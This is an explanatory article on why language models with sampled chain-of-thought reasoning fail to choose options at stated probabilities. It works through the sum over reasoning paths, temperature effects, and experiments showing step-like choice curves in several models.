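# Chain-of-thought reasoning as a source of randomness that bypasses a model's intended probabilities

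## What does it mean for a language model to choose with an intended probability?

A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. People now use such programs to make choices, and some of those choices should be made at random, with set probabilities. The simplest example is flipping a slightly biased coin. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. They sent each version of the prompt 100 times, in separate calls with no record of earlier ones. When the prompt sets the probability of "1" at 49 percent, a model that follows the instruction should answer "1" in about 49 of the 100 calls. Either answer is acceptable in any one call, so a failure shows up only in the totals. In this test, the models answered "0" nearly every time.

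The 49 percent is the intended probability, the probability with which the model ought to choose an option, whether the prompt states it or the model derives it. The choice frequency is the share of runs in which the model chooses that option. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) define the task as running one prompt many times, with a different random seed each time, and comparing the tally of choices from a fixed list of options with a target probability for each. The tally also varies by chance. If a model chooses an option with a true probability of 49 percent, the option will come up between 39 and 59 times in roughly 95 percent of experiments with 100 runs. A count of 45 would therefore be no evidence against the model, but a count of 2 would be.

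### From a prompt to an answer

Models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The vocabulary of possible tokens is fixed and usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the network takes in all the text so far, prompt included, and computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

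pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting outside the network. A separate routine, the sampler, then generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick one token, so that a token with probability 0.2 is picked in about a fifth of draws. The program adds that token to the text and starts the next step.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which a customer-support system responds to a refund request by choosing among four candidate tokens. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and refusing −1.0. At temperature 1, these scores become probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. At temperature 0.5, the leading token rises to 87 percent and refusing falls to almost zero. At temperature 2, the leading token falls to 45 percent and refusing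 rises to 8 percent. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution but never changes the ranking. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the top-scoring token instead.

Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced one such method, top-p sampling, under the name nucleus sampling. The sampler keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.8 and temperature 1, the refund example keeps two tokens, with probabilities of 76 and 24 percent. The cut rules out asking a question, which previously had a 14 percent chance.

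When a model chooses between "1" and "0" with reasoning switched off, its answer can be a single token, and so a single draw. With reasoning on, the model first generates a reasoning text, or chain of thought, and the sampler draws every token of that too. Each token becomes part of the input for all later steps. Two runs of one prompt can agree for ten words, differ at the eleventh because the sampler drew "but" in one and "so" in the other, and end in opposite answers. Each text generated this way is a reasoning path. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of only twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. With the same input and the same numerical conditions, a standard network computes the same scores every time, so the variation between paths can come entirely from the draws. Hydari and Iqbal also correct the common misreading that the network itself moves at random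 among lines of thought.

Runs can differ even at temperature zero because numerical conditions shift. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mostly to server load. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and a different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. The totals then differ slightly. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference is enough to swap them, and everything after the swap may change. Like the sampler's random numbers, this variation is unrelated to the 49 percent in the prompt.

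### Mixed strategies and matching pennies

The 49 percent prompt is a request for what game theory calls a mixed strategy, a plan that assigns a probability to each action and leaves the choice between them to chance. A plan that names one action is called a pure strategy.

The usual illustration is matching pennies. Two players each lay down a penny, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. If the pennies match, the player named Even takes both, and if they differ, Odd does. Suppose Even plays heads with probability q. If Odd plays tails, Odd wins a penny with probability q and loses one with probability 1 − q, for an average gain of 2q − 1. If Odd plays heads, the average gain is 1 − 2q. So if Even plays heads 70 percent of the time, Odd can gain an average of 0.4 of a penny per round by always playing tails, and if Even always plays heads, Odd can win a penny every round. Only when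 q = ½ is Odd's average gain zero whichever side Odd plays. By the same calculation with the roles exchanged, Odd must also play heads with probability ½ to prevent Even from gaining on average.

Each choice has to be independent of the earlier ones, in addition to the frequencies being right. A player who alternates between heads and tails chooses each half the time, but loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern. People who try to be random also tend to switch too often. When a model answers in separate conversations, its choices are largely independent because no run has access to the others, but this also means that no run can correct an imbalance in the others.

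Against an opponent who plays heads and tails equally often, both choices earn the same on average, so even a player who has worked all this out has no reason to prefer either one on a given round. The player can work out the odds by reasoning, but needs something random, such as a coin flip, to choose the action.

### Three quantities that share a name

The statement that a model "has a 30 percent probability of choosing A" is ambiguous. The 30 percent could be a number in the text, either given in the prompt or reached in the model's reasoning. It could be the answer-token probability, which is calculated from the network's scores at the point where the answer is due. Or it could be the choice frequency, which is how often the model chooses A over many runs.

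The probability a prompt requests, the probability a model assigns to an answer, and how often the model gives that answer can all differ. Suppose a prompt asks for A with probability 30 percent and B otherwise, and that with reasoning off the model assigns A 20 percent and B 80 percent. At temperature 1, with no top-p cutoff, A then comes up in 20 percent of runs. Temperature 0.5 in effect squares both probabilities and rescales them, which lowers A to about 6 percent. With reasoning on, suppose the reasoning happens to end in favour of A in 10 runs out of 100, and the answer token in those runs is A with probability 99 percent. In the other 90 runs, the reasoning ends in favour of B, and A has a probability of 1 percent. A then comes up in about 11 of the 100 runs.

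| Setting | Number in the text | Answer-token probability of A, from the scores at temperature 1 | Choice frequency of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, temperature 1 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Immediate answer, temperature 0.5 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Reasoning, temperature 1 | 30% | 99% or 1%, depending on the run | 11% |

In the reasoning row, the answer-token probability is never near 30 percent or 11 percent. The scores just before the answer show where this one reasoning path led, but very little about how often other paths would have led to a different answer. For this reason, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on sampled outputs in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, and they switched reasoning off when they inspected the scores.

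Real models show these gaps too. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, compared the probabilities that models gave to answer tokens with the odds implied by a text, such as those of a fair coin. Even the best models they tested matched those odds poorly, and the identity, order and frequency of the words all shifted the result. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, worked mostly with GPT-4o, a model with further training in following instructions. It correctly described a 70/30 distribution when asked, but gave the same answer in all 200 calls that asked it to sample from that distribution. On some of their targets, the scores of the top two tokens differed by more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one at temperature 1. Flattening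 a gap of 14 to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

### Why writing the number down does not set the odds

An ordinary program that has to act at random computes the probability of each action, then uses a random number generator to pick one. Gu and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning agents, which are trained by trial and error to earn reward, rely on this kind of external sampling. A language model also has a sampler, but it picks tokens, which often don't correspond one-to-one with actions. For example, "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token.

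When the reasoning text contains the sentence "I should answer 1 with probability 49 percent", no random number generator receives the 49. The sampler uses the scores, the temperature and the top-p cut-off, and the sentence changes neither the temperature nor the cut-off. Like any other text in the input, it can only change the scores of later tokens. It may change them a great deal, but no mechanism makes the resulting probability of answering 1 equal 49 percent.

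For a model that answers immediately to choose "1" with 49 percent probability at temperature 1, the score of "1" would have to be ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, below the score of "0". At temperature 0.5 the correct gap is 0.02. A standard network does not receive the temperature as an input, so scores that were correct at one temperature would be wrong at another. With reasoning on, the model could also reach 49 percent if its reasoning paths split in that proportion between the two answers, but the sampler does nothing to arrange that split either.

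### Where a faithful mixture matters

Choosing with intended probabilities is most clearly useful against an observant opponent. Gu and colleagues describe a security agent that can inspect one of four servers per request, and an attacker who has studied the agent's habits and picks one server to attack. The attack fails only if the agent inspects that server, so the attacker does best by picking the server the agent is least likely to inspect. If the agent inspects each server with a probability of 25 percent, the attack succeeds 75 percent of the time, and no other set of probabilities protects the servers better. If the probabilities are 40, 30, 25 and 5 percent, the agent inspects just as often but is easier to predict, and the attacker can pick the last server and succeed 95 percent of the time.

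Audits work on the same principle, since a taxpayer who can tell which returns the authority will check can cheat on the others. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gives the further example of shops that hold sales at random so that rivals and customers cannot anticipate the price. It also notes that delegating such decisions to language models adds a complication, because many users may rely on the same model. If its choices lean the same way for all of them, an opponent could use what it learns from playing one copy against the rest.

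Following the intended probabilities can matter even when there is no opponent. Yang and Zhang gave models a routine genetics problem in which a short stretch of sequenced RNA (a "read") fits two similar genes equally well, and the model must assign it to one of them. So far 1,000 reads have fitted only gene A and 1,500 only gene B, and the final counts should reflect the true activity of the two genes. In their reasoning, the models derived the sensible policy of assigning the read to A with probability 40 percent. Suppose 500 such reads arrive, each in its own call. If the model follows this policy, the counts end at about 1,200 and 1,800, which preserves the ratio of two to three. If it always picks the likelier gene, the counts end at 1,000 and 2,000, and gene B appears twice as active as gene A.

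## How does sampled reasoning set the probability of the final choice?

After working out the 40 percent policy for an ambiguous read, a model still has to assign that read to a gene. How often it picks gene A depends on how often it produces each reasoning path and which answer tends to follow each one.

### The sum over reasoning paths

Write x for the prompt, r for a reasoning path and a for the choice. The probability that a run produces path r and then choice a is the probability of the path times the probability of the choice given that path. Each run follows exactly one path, so adding up these products over all possible paths gives the total probability of the choice:

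P(a|x) = Σᵣ P(r|x) · P(a|r,x)

The factor P(r|x), the weight of the path, is the probability that the model generates this particular text from the prompt. It is the product of the probabilities of the path's tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a path has 500 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8, its weight is about 10⁻⁴⁸. Runs almost never repeat a path of that length, so the important quantity in practice is the combined weight of all the paths that lead towards the same answer. The other factor, P(a|r,x), is the conditional choice probability, which is the chance of choice a after the model has generated the path. The total, P(a|x), is the value that the frequency of choice a approaches as the number of runs grows.

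The intended probability is not a term in this formula, so it can affect the result only by changing the path weights or the conditional choice probabilities.

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) uses the same sum for mathematics and coding problems. It treats the reasoning path as a latent variable, an intermediate quantity that affects the answer but that the reader need not see.

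### Variation between paths and within them

Score a run as 1 if the model chooses A and 0 if it doesn't. Let p(r) be the probability of A given path r, and let p be the average of p(r) over all paths, weighted by how likely they are. The variance of a yes/no outcome is p(1 − p), and the law of total variance splits it in two:

p(1 − p) = E[p(r)(1 − p(r))] + Var[p(r)]

Here E is the weighted average over paths. E[p(r)(1 − p(r))] is the variation within paths, or how much the choice would still vary if the model answered many times from the same path. Var[p(r)] is the variation between paths, or how much the chance of A differs from one path to another. *MMR1* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this split for right and wrong answers, as part of a method for selecting training problems.

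Information theory has a parallel version:

H(A) = I(A;R) + H(A|R)

H(A) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of its unpredictability that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for an outcome that is certain. H(A|R) is the average entropy that remains once the path is known. I(A;R), the mutual information, is how much knowing the path reduces the entropy on average.

Two models could both choose A in 30 percent of runs, with the randomness entering at different stages. In one, every reasoning path leaves A with a probability of 0.30, and sampling the answer token determines the choice. In the other, 30 percent of paths make A certain and 70 percent rule it out, so the choice is settled before the answer token is sampled. Knowing where the randomness enters doesn't establish whether the frequency is right.

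When nearly all the variation in the final choice comes from differences between reasoning paths, the choice is mostly determined by which path the model samples. Resampling the answer from the same path would almost always give the same choice, while starting again from the prompt might give a different one. Any habit of wording or argument that makes one kind of path more common therefore makes the choices those paths lead to more likely.

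Reasoning texts can contain many such draws. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) reports that reasoning made up 55 to 64 percent of the tokens in the outputs it examined. It also reports that the reasoning tokens were harder to predict, with an average negative log-probability 1.15 to 1.73 times as high as that of the final-answer tokens. Most of this randomness may not affect the choice, since two reasoning paths can differ in every sentence and still make the same argument. A choice between two options can reflect at most one bit of the randomness.

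### An example with an intended probability of 30 percent

Suppose a model is prompted to choose A with probability 30 percent and B otherwise, and its reasoning paths fall into three groups. The numbers are invented.

| What the path contains | Weight | Probability of A on such a path | Contribution to P(A) | Contribution to within-path variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An argument for B as the likelier option | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0079 |
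| An imagined random draw that lands on A | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.119 | 0.0012 |
| No decision | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 | 0.0168 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.151 | 0.0259 |

The model chooses A in about 15 percent of runs, half the intended 30 percent, even though every reasoning path may state the intended rate correctly. The choice has a total variance of 0.151 × 0.849, or about 0.128. Differences between paths account for 0.102 of this, or 80 percent, and the rest is variance within paths. The path accounts for a similar share of the choice's entropy, 0.47 of 0.61 bits, or 76 percent.

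The answer token has the intended odds only on the undecided paths, which supply less than 3 of the 15 percentage points. Almost all the rest comes from imagined draws, which do occur in real reasoning texts. The frequency of A therefore depends mostly on how often the model writes about a draw that lands on A.

If the conditional probabilities and the share of undecided paths stayed the same, the imagined-draw paths would need a weight of about 0.27 instead of 0.12 to reach 30 percent, and the weight of the arguments for B would have to fall by the same amount. The imagined-draw paths would need a weight of about 0.08 if the prompt asked for 10 percent, and about 0.37 if it asked for 40 percent. When most paths settle the choice, the mixture is faithful only if the path weights change with the intended probability, by almost the same amount.

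Suppose instead that the weights depend only on which option is more likely. As the intended probability of A rises from 1 to 49 percent, the choice frequency rises only from about 13 to 17 percent, because only the undecided paths respond to the change. At 51 percent, A becomes the more likely option, the arguments shift to favor A, and the frequency jumps to 83 percent. This model would also look perfectly faithful at an intended probability of 14 percent, where its frequency matches the target. A match at one target is therefore weak evidence, and a test has to vary the target and check whether the choice frequency tracks it.

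### Why correct token sampling does not help

The sampler in this example draws every token with exactly the probability the network assigned, so over many runs each path appears in proportion to its probability. Correct sampling guarantees that the frequency of the choice will match the sum over paths, but it doesn't guarantee that the sum equals 0.30.

For the total probability of A to match the 30 percent given in the prompt, the network's token probabilities must balance across texts that never appear together. If half of all paths open with a remark that leaves A a 10 percent chance, the other half must leave A a 50 percent chance. A run that took one opening contains no record of the other. The network could in principle have learned scores that balance in this way, but no step of the sampling procedure adds up the weights of the paths leading to A and corrects any difference from the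 number in the prompt. Gu and colleagues describe the requirement as getting the precise values of the intended policy into the random generation of tokens, and they find that current models fail to do this.

### What the answer token's probability can and cannot show

When a model answers immediately, reading the probability of the answer token can replace running the prompt hundreds of times. Miller (2024) recommends this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because the token's probability is then the exact expected score, so no sampling noise remains. He limits the advice to tests without a chain of thought.

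Measured after a reasoning text, the answer's probability is only P(a|r,x) for that one path, which may already have determined the choice. In the invented example, an experimenter who inspected one of the undecided paths would see a probability of exactly 30 percent for A and might conclude that the model was following its instructions, although it chooses A in only 15 percent of runs.

Gu and colleagues therefore inspected scores only with reasoning off. When asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, the reasoning model OLMo3-7B-Think put 69 percent of its probability on 3, while its base model, which had not gone through the later stages of training, gave each digit between about 6 and 14 percent. These figures apply to immediate answers. With reasoning on, the choice frequency could be quite different, because the sum then runs over other paths.

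*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) measured this problem in language models used as judges, which read a claim and its evidence and return one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting or insufficient. The judges had to write a short piece of reasoning before the verdict. Over 279 responses, the verdict token had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In 57 of them, the judge gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, and the word for "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens. *Cherry-pick Override* attributes this to the order of the output, since the judge commits to a verdict in its reasoning and the verdict token only copies it.

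The judges may have noticed the conflict even when they gave "conflicting" a near-zero probability. In a separate test, the same project gave judges the evidence again in a fresh conversation and asked whether it pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra said yes in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier returned a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. The experiments show that very little variation remained within each reasoning path. Because they did not repeat the draws for each claim, they do not show how often another path would have led to a different verdict.

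Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found a milder version when models rated the quality of texts. On one set of comparisons, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When the model had to say which of two texts was better, the standard deviation dropped from 0.065 to 0.002. They interpret this as uncertainty that disappears when the model commits to one reasoning text. They always took the top-scoring token while generating the reasoning, so each distribution comes from a single path. The variation therefore fell within a path, and some or all of the lost spread might reappear between paths.

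### Why temperature cannot be tuned to the target

When a model chooses immediately between two options, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. If the model gives A a probability of 20 percent when the prompt asks for 30, a temperature of about 1.64 corrects the error. The method is clumsy, because it needs a new temperature for every prompt and can never move A past 50 percent, but the right setting can be calculated from the model's scores. Foster observed this effect in matching pennies, where raising the temperature pushed immediate answers towards one half, whatever the equilibrium probability was.

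With reasoning on, temperature rescales the probabilities at every token of the path. The effect on the final choice depends on where the possible paths diverge. In another invented example, one path leads to A with probability 0.30, and seven lead to B with probability 0.10 each. If all eight paths diverge at a single token, halving the temperature squares the eight probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. This raises A to 56 percent, because A's path is more probable than any single B path. If an early token instead separates A from B, and a later token separates the seven B paths, halving the temperature lowers A to 16 percent, because B's combined probability at the early token is 0.70.

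| Where the paths part | A at temperature 0.5 | A at temperature 1 | A at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight at one token | 56% | 30% | 20% |
| A from B first, then the seven B paths | 16% | 30% | 40% |

The two cases have identical path weights at temperature 1, but they respond to temperature changes in opposite directions. A real reasoning text has hundreds of such branching points, and higher temperatures also introduce unusual tokens that lead to texts the model would otherwise rarely produce. To find the temperature that gives 30 percent, an experimenter would have to run the prompt many times at each setting. That temperature might not work for another prompt, and there may be no setting that works.

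Arzhantsev and colleagues distinguish sharpening the distribution of complete outputs from sharpening the distribution of answers. Sharpening complete outputs makes different derivations of the same answer compete with each other, which is how A gains in the top row of the table. Their method generates several paths, then produces one answer that is likely under all of them together. This strengthens answers with broad support, so it would also distort a mixture that was already correct.

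Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 2, and separately varied top-p and top-k, a cut-off that keeps only the k most likely tokens. When the models had to pick uniformly from a set, the results failed a statistical test of fit at every setting. Higher temperatures brought the frequencies closer to the target, but the samples still failed at temperatures between 2.5 and 10, and many outputs no longer had the required format. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, which should help most when the target is uniform, so these failures are strong evidence against temperature as a remedy.

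A program could also change the temperature for the answer token but not for the reasoning. In the 30 percent example, answering at temperature zero would turn the conditional probabilities of 0.01, 0.99 and 0.30 into 0, 1 and 0. The model would then choose A in 12 percent of runs, and all the variation would come from which reasoning path the model sampled. Miller warns that lowering the temperature can have the same effect on test scores, shifting variance from the answers to a single question into the differences between questions, and that it can also bias the average.

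### Averaging over paths to find one answer

Researchers have averaged over reasoning paths since at least 2022, though for a different purpose, to improve accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, generated 40 outputs for each problem and returned the most common final answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of the model PaLM-540B from 56.5 percent with a single top-scoring output to 74.4 percent. Counting the answers estimates the sum over paths without computing any path's weight, because sampling already produces paths in proportion to their weights.

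Self-consistency then keeps only the answer with the largest total, which is sensible when one answer is correct and the paths are fallible attempts to reach it. But it would defeat a mixed strategy. If a model should choose A 30 percent of the time and B otherwise, and each path favours A with exactly that probability, a majority of 40 paths would favour A in well under 1 percent of votes, so the model would almost always choose B.

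### Measuring the two parts with nested sampling

Running a prompt many times and recording one answer per run gives the choice frequency, but it cannot separate variation between reasoning paths from variation within a path. With only one answer per path, a path that made A certain looks the same as one that gave A a 30 percent chance and happened to produce it. In *MMR1*, Leng and colleagues propose to estimate the within-path variance as p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate, but that is the total variance.

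An experimenter can estimate the within-path and between-path variance by nested sampling, which generates n reasoning paths and then m separate answers from each. The share of A among a path's answers, s, estimates p(r), the probability of A after that path. Averaging s(1 − s) · m/(m − 1) over the paths estimates the within-path variance. The variance of s across paths overstates the between-path variance because each share is noisy, so the experimenter subtracts the within-path variance divided by m. If the interface reveals the model's token scores and the answer is a single token, the probability of A after each path can replace the m sampled answers. Averaging these probabilities over many paths estimates the overall probability of A, which a single path can misrepresent.

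Liao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use this arrangement for mathematics and science problems, typically with 16 paths and 4 answers from each. Reasoning accounts for most of the tokens, so extra answers from an existing path take little compute. They also add little, because in their analysis repeated answers from one path behave almost as if perfectly correlated, while answers from separate paths behave as independent trials. Their aim was to raise the chance of at least one correct answer, and the correlation may not be as strong when a prompt asks for a random choice.

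In the invented 30 percent example, such correlation limits how much extra answers from the same path improve an estimate of the choice frequency. With 100 paths and one answer each, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points. Taking ten answers from each path reduces it only to 3.2 points, whereas 1,000 separate paths would reduce it to 1.1. An experimenter who treated the 1,000 answers from 100 paths as independent would also report 1.1 points, understating the standard error by a factor of almost three.

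The split also depends on where the experimenter ends the path. If the path includes a closing line such as "so I choose B", hardly any variation can remain within it. An earlier cut leaves more of the reasoning to be generated afresh, so less of the variation falls between paths and more falls within them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cuts the reasoning at every step and generates 50 continuations from each cut to trace how the probability of the final answer changes as the text grows.

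## How closely do reasoning models follow probabilities they are given?

Yang and Zhang compared choice frequencies with stated probabilities from 0 to 100 percent, a comparison that needs only one answer per run. At a stated probability of 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls.

### A step instead of a slope

If a model follows the instruction, a graph of how often it answers "1" against the target probability is a straight diagonal. Gemini 2.5 Pro's graph was close to a step. The model almost never answered "1" when the target was below 50 percent and almost always did when it was above. Seven other models' graphs had the same shape.

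Yang and Zhang also measure how step-like a curve is by multiplying the area between the curve and the diagonal by four. A model that follows its targets exactly scores 0. A perfect step scores 1 because it leaves two triangles, each with an area of one eighth. In a version of the prompt that asked for two answers per call, the first answer scored 0.958.

If a model's choices follow a step function, they depend only on which of the two stated probabilities is larger. Raising one option's target probability from 5 to 45 percent changes almost nothing, while raising it from 49 to 51 percent reverses nearly every answer. A user who wants an option to appear occasionally will hardly ever see it, whether they ask for it 10 or 40 percent of the time.

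The same step appeared when the models had to work out the probability themselves. In the genetics problem, where the reasoning correctly arrived at a 40 percent chance for gene A, all five models tested assigned the read to gene A in close to 0 percent of runs. When Yang and Zhang changed the read counts to raise the correct probability above one half, the models assigned it to gene A nearly every time. Misunderstanding the task cannot explain this, because the reasoning text contained the correct policy.

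The pattern is less consistent with three options. Yang and Zhang fixed the probability of "1" at 40 percent, varied that of "2" from 0 to 60 percent, and gave the rest to "0". When "2" had zero probability, the models answered "0" nearly every time, although the correct rate was 60 percent. When "2" had 10 percent, "0" was still the most likely option at 50 percent, but its frequency ranged from 0 to 100 percent across five models. The claim that a model always picks the most likely option therefore describes choices between two options well, but not choices among more.

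### Foster's experiment

Yang and Zhang did not run their models with reasoning switched off, so their results cannot show whether reasoning produces the step. Foster ran three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with reasoning on and off, using the same weights for both: Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. He ran them on local hardware at temperature 1, with no top-p or top-k cut-off. He also tested three commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, through their providers' interfaces, but only with reasoning on.

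Foster prompted the model to choose one of two letters with given probabilities, for example J with probability 25 percent and the other letter with probability 75 percent. The task had no opponent and no prizes. Foster used nine probabilities for the named letter: 1, 10, 25, 33⅓, 50, 66⅔, 75, 90 and 99 percent.

Language models also have biases toward particular letters and positions, which could be mistaken for a response to the given probability. Foster therefore wrote 12 variants of the prompt for every target. The variants use three pairs of letters (J and F, K and Q, W and Z). Within a pair, either letter can be the named one, and either can come first in the list. Averaging over the variants cancels a fixed bias toward J or toward the first position, and comparing them shows how strong such biases are.

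Every decision began in a fresh conversation. Each open-weight model gave 40 valid replies per variant, or 480 per target. The commercial models gave 10 per variant, or 120 per target, to limit the cost. At a true frequency of one half, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points with 480 replies and 9 points with 120. These samples are too small to detect slight deviations from the target, especially for the commercial models, but the deviations Foster found were far larger than the margins of error.

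### Choices with reasoning on

At the eight unequal targets, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 each gave 3,840 replies with reasoning and chose the likelier letter every time. A model that followed the target probabilities would have chosen the less likely letter about 666 times. Nemotron chose it 46 times. Among the commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never chose it in 960 replies each, and GPT-6 Luna chose it 6 times. Each would have chosen it about 166 times if it had followed the targets.

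The few exceptions came mostly at moderate targets. All six of Luna's were at 25 or 33⅓ percent, and 18 of Nemotron's 46 were at 33⅓ percent. Even at that target, Nemotron chose the less likely letter in under 4 percent of replies.

The sampler added a great deal of randomness to the wording of Qwen3.8's reasoning, but this did not make the model's choices random. Its 3,840 choices came from thousands of different reasoning paths, yet the choice frequency was 0 or 100 percent, so the choice did not vary between paths or within them.

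Foster summarises each model by its mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between choice frequency and target across the nine targets. Because of chance, even a model that chose at exactly the target probabilities would have an error of about 1.3 percentage points with 480 replies per target and 2.5 with 120. With reasoning, the six models had errors between 15.5 and 18.7 points.

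The differences within that range mean little. A model that always picks the likelier letter misses the targets on each side of one half by 1, 10, 25 and 33⅓ points. Its error averages 15.4 points over the nine targets, even if it is perfect at one half. Any error above 15.4 comes from the one-half target, apart from the small effect of the few exceptions. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the lowest error, 15.5, only because it chose the named letter 51 percent of the time at one half. It matched Qwen3.8, which had an error of 18.4, exactly at the other eight targets.

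### The same weights with reasoning off

Immediate answers from the three open-weight models differed much more. The table gives the rounded percentage of replies that chose the named letter, averaged over both listing orders.

| Stated probability | Qwen3.8, immediate | Qwen3.8, reasoning | Gemma 4, immediate | Gemma 4, reasoning | Nemotron, immediate | Nemotron, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
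| 1% | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| 10% | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 2 |
| 25% | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 2 |
| 33⅓% | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 4 |
| 50% | 66 | 77 | 75 | 70 | 81 | 90 |
| 66⅔% | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 99 |
| 75% | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| 90% | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 99% | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | 9.1 | 18.4 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 29.8 | 18.7 |

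Qwen3.8 is the clearest case of reasoning making a model follow probabilities less closely. When it answered immediately, it roughly followed them, coming within five percentage points of the target at 10, 25, 33⅓ and 90 percent. However, it chose a letter with a stated probability of 1 percent more often than one with 10 percent, and its frequency stayed at 89 percent as the target rose from 66⅔ to 90. At unequal targets, it chose the less likely letter in 14.7 percent of immediate replies, whereas following the stated probabilities would give 17.3 percent. With reasoning, it never chose the less likely letter, and its mean error doubled. The only notable improvement was at the 1 percent target, where the frequency of the named letter fell from 18 percent to zero.

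Reasoning made almost no difference for Gemma 4. Even when answering immediately, it always chose the more likely option at the unequal targets. Its error fell slightly with reasoning, from 18.2 to 17.6 points, entirely because of the equal target. Foster notes that people are known to do the opposite and match probabilities, meaning they tend to spread their choices roughly in proportion to the stated odds.

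Reasoning brought Nemotron closer to the target probabilities, even though it made the model choose the more likely letter almost every time. In its immediate answers, Nemotron chose the less likely letter 1,450 times, more than twice the correct number. It favoured the letter named in the prompt whatever its probability, and chose that letter in 56 percent of replies when the prompt asked for 1 percent. With reasoning, it chose the less likely letter only 46 times, which was too few but a smaller error overall.

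Reasoning therefore raised one model's error, lowered another's and left the third's about the same. In both models whose immediate answers varied, however, reasoning made the choice follow the order of the two stated numbers more strictly. Whether this brought the frequencies closer to the targets depended on how the model answered without reasoning.

### When neither option is likelier

When the target is one half, the two stated probabilities are equal, so neither answer is favored. In this case, the answers varied in all six models, and the variation depended on features of the prompt that should have been irrelevant. The next table shows the percentage of replies that chose the named letter when the prompt listed it first and when the prompt listed it second.

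| Model | Immediate, named letter first | Immediate, named letter second | Reasoning, named letter first | Reasoning, named letter second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 77 | 56 | 75 | 78 |
| Gemma 4 | 53 | 97 | 45 | 95 |
| Nemotron | 66 | 96 | 84 | 95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not run | not run | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | not run | not run | 77 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not run | not run | 35 | 67 |

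Gemini's overall 51 percent is the average of 35 percent in one order and 67 percent in the other. It chose the second letter in the list about two thirds of the time in both orders. This bias is clear in either version of the prompt alone but cancels out when the results are pooled. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the difference between the two orders is small enough to be chance, with 60 replies in each.

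Qwen3.8 with reasoning instead chose the named letter about 77 percent of the time, regardless of its position. Gemma 4 showed both patterns, choosing the named letter 95 percent of the time when it came second and slightly less than half the time when it came first.

Reasoning did not consistently strengthen the listing-order effect in this task. At the one-half target, the gap between the two orders shrank from 21 to 3 points for Qwen3.8 and from 30 to 11 for Nemotron, but grew from 44 to 49 for Gemma 4. At the 1 percent target, Nemotron's immediate answers chose the named letter 38 percent of the time when it came first and 74 percent when it came second, and reasoning nearly eliminated that gap. In the matching-pennies game that Foster ran alongside this task, however, reasoning raised the share of Nemotron's answers that chose the first-listed action from 50 to 82 percent.

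Yang and Zhang found that habits of this sort stop affecting the choice as soon as the probabilities differ. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro eleven pairs of words at equal probabilities. It chose "sun" over "moon" 98 percent of the time, and it mildly favoured whichever word came first. They then lowered the first word in each pair to 49 percent and raised the second to 51. The model never chose the first word, even when it was "sun".

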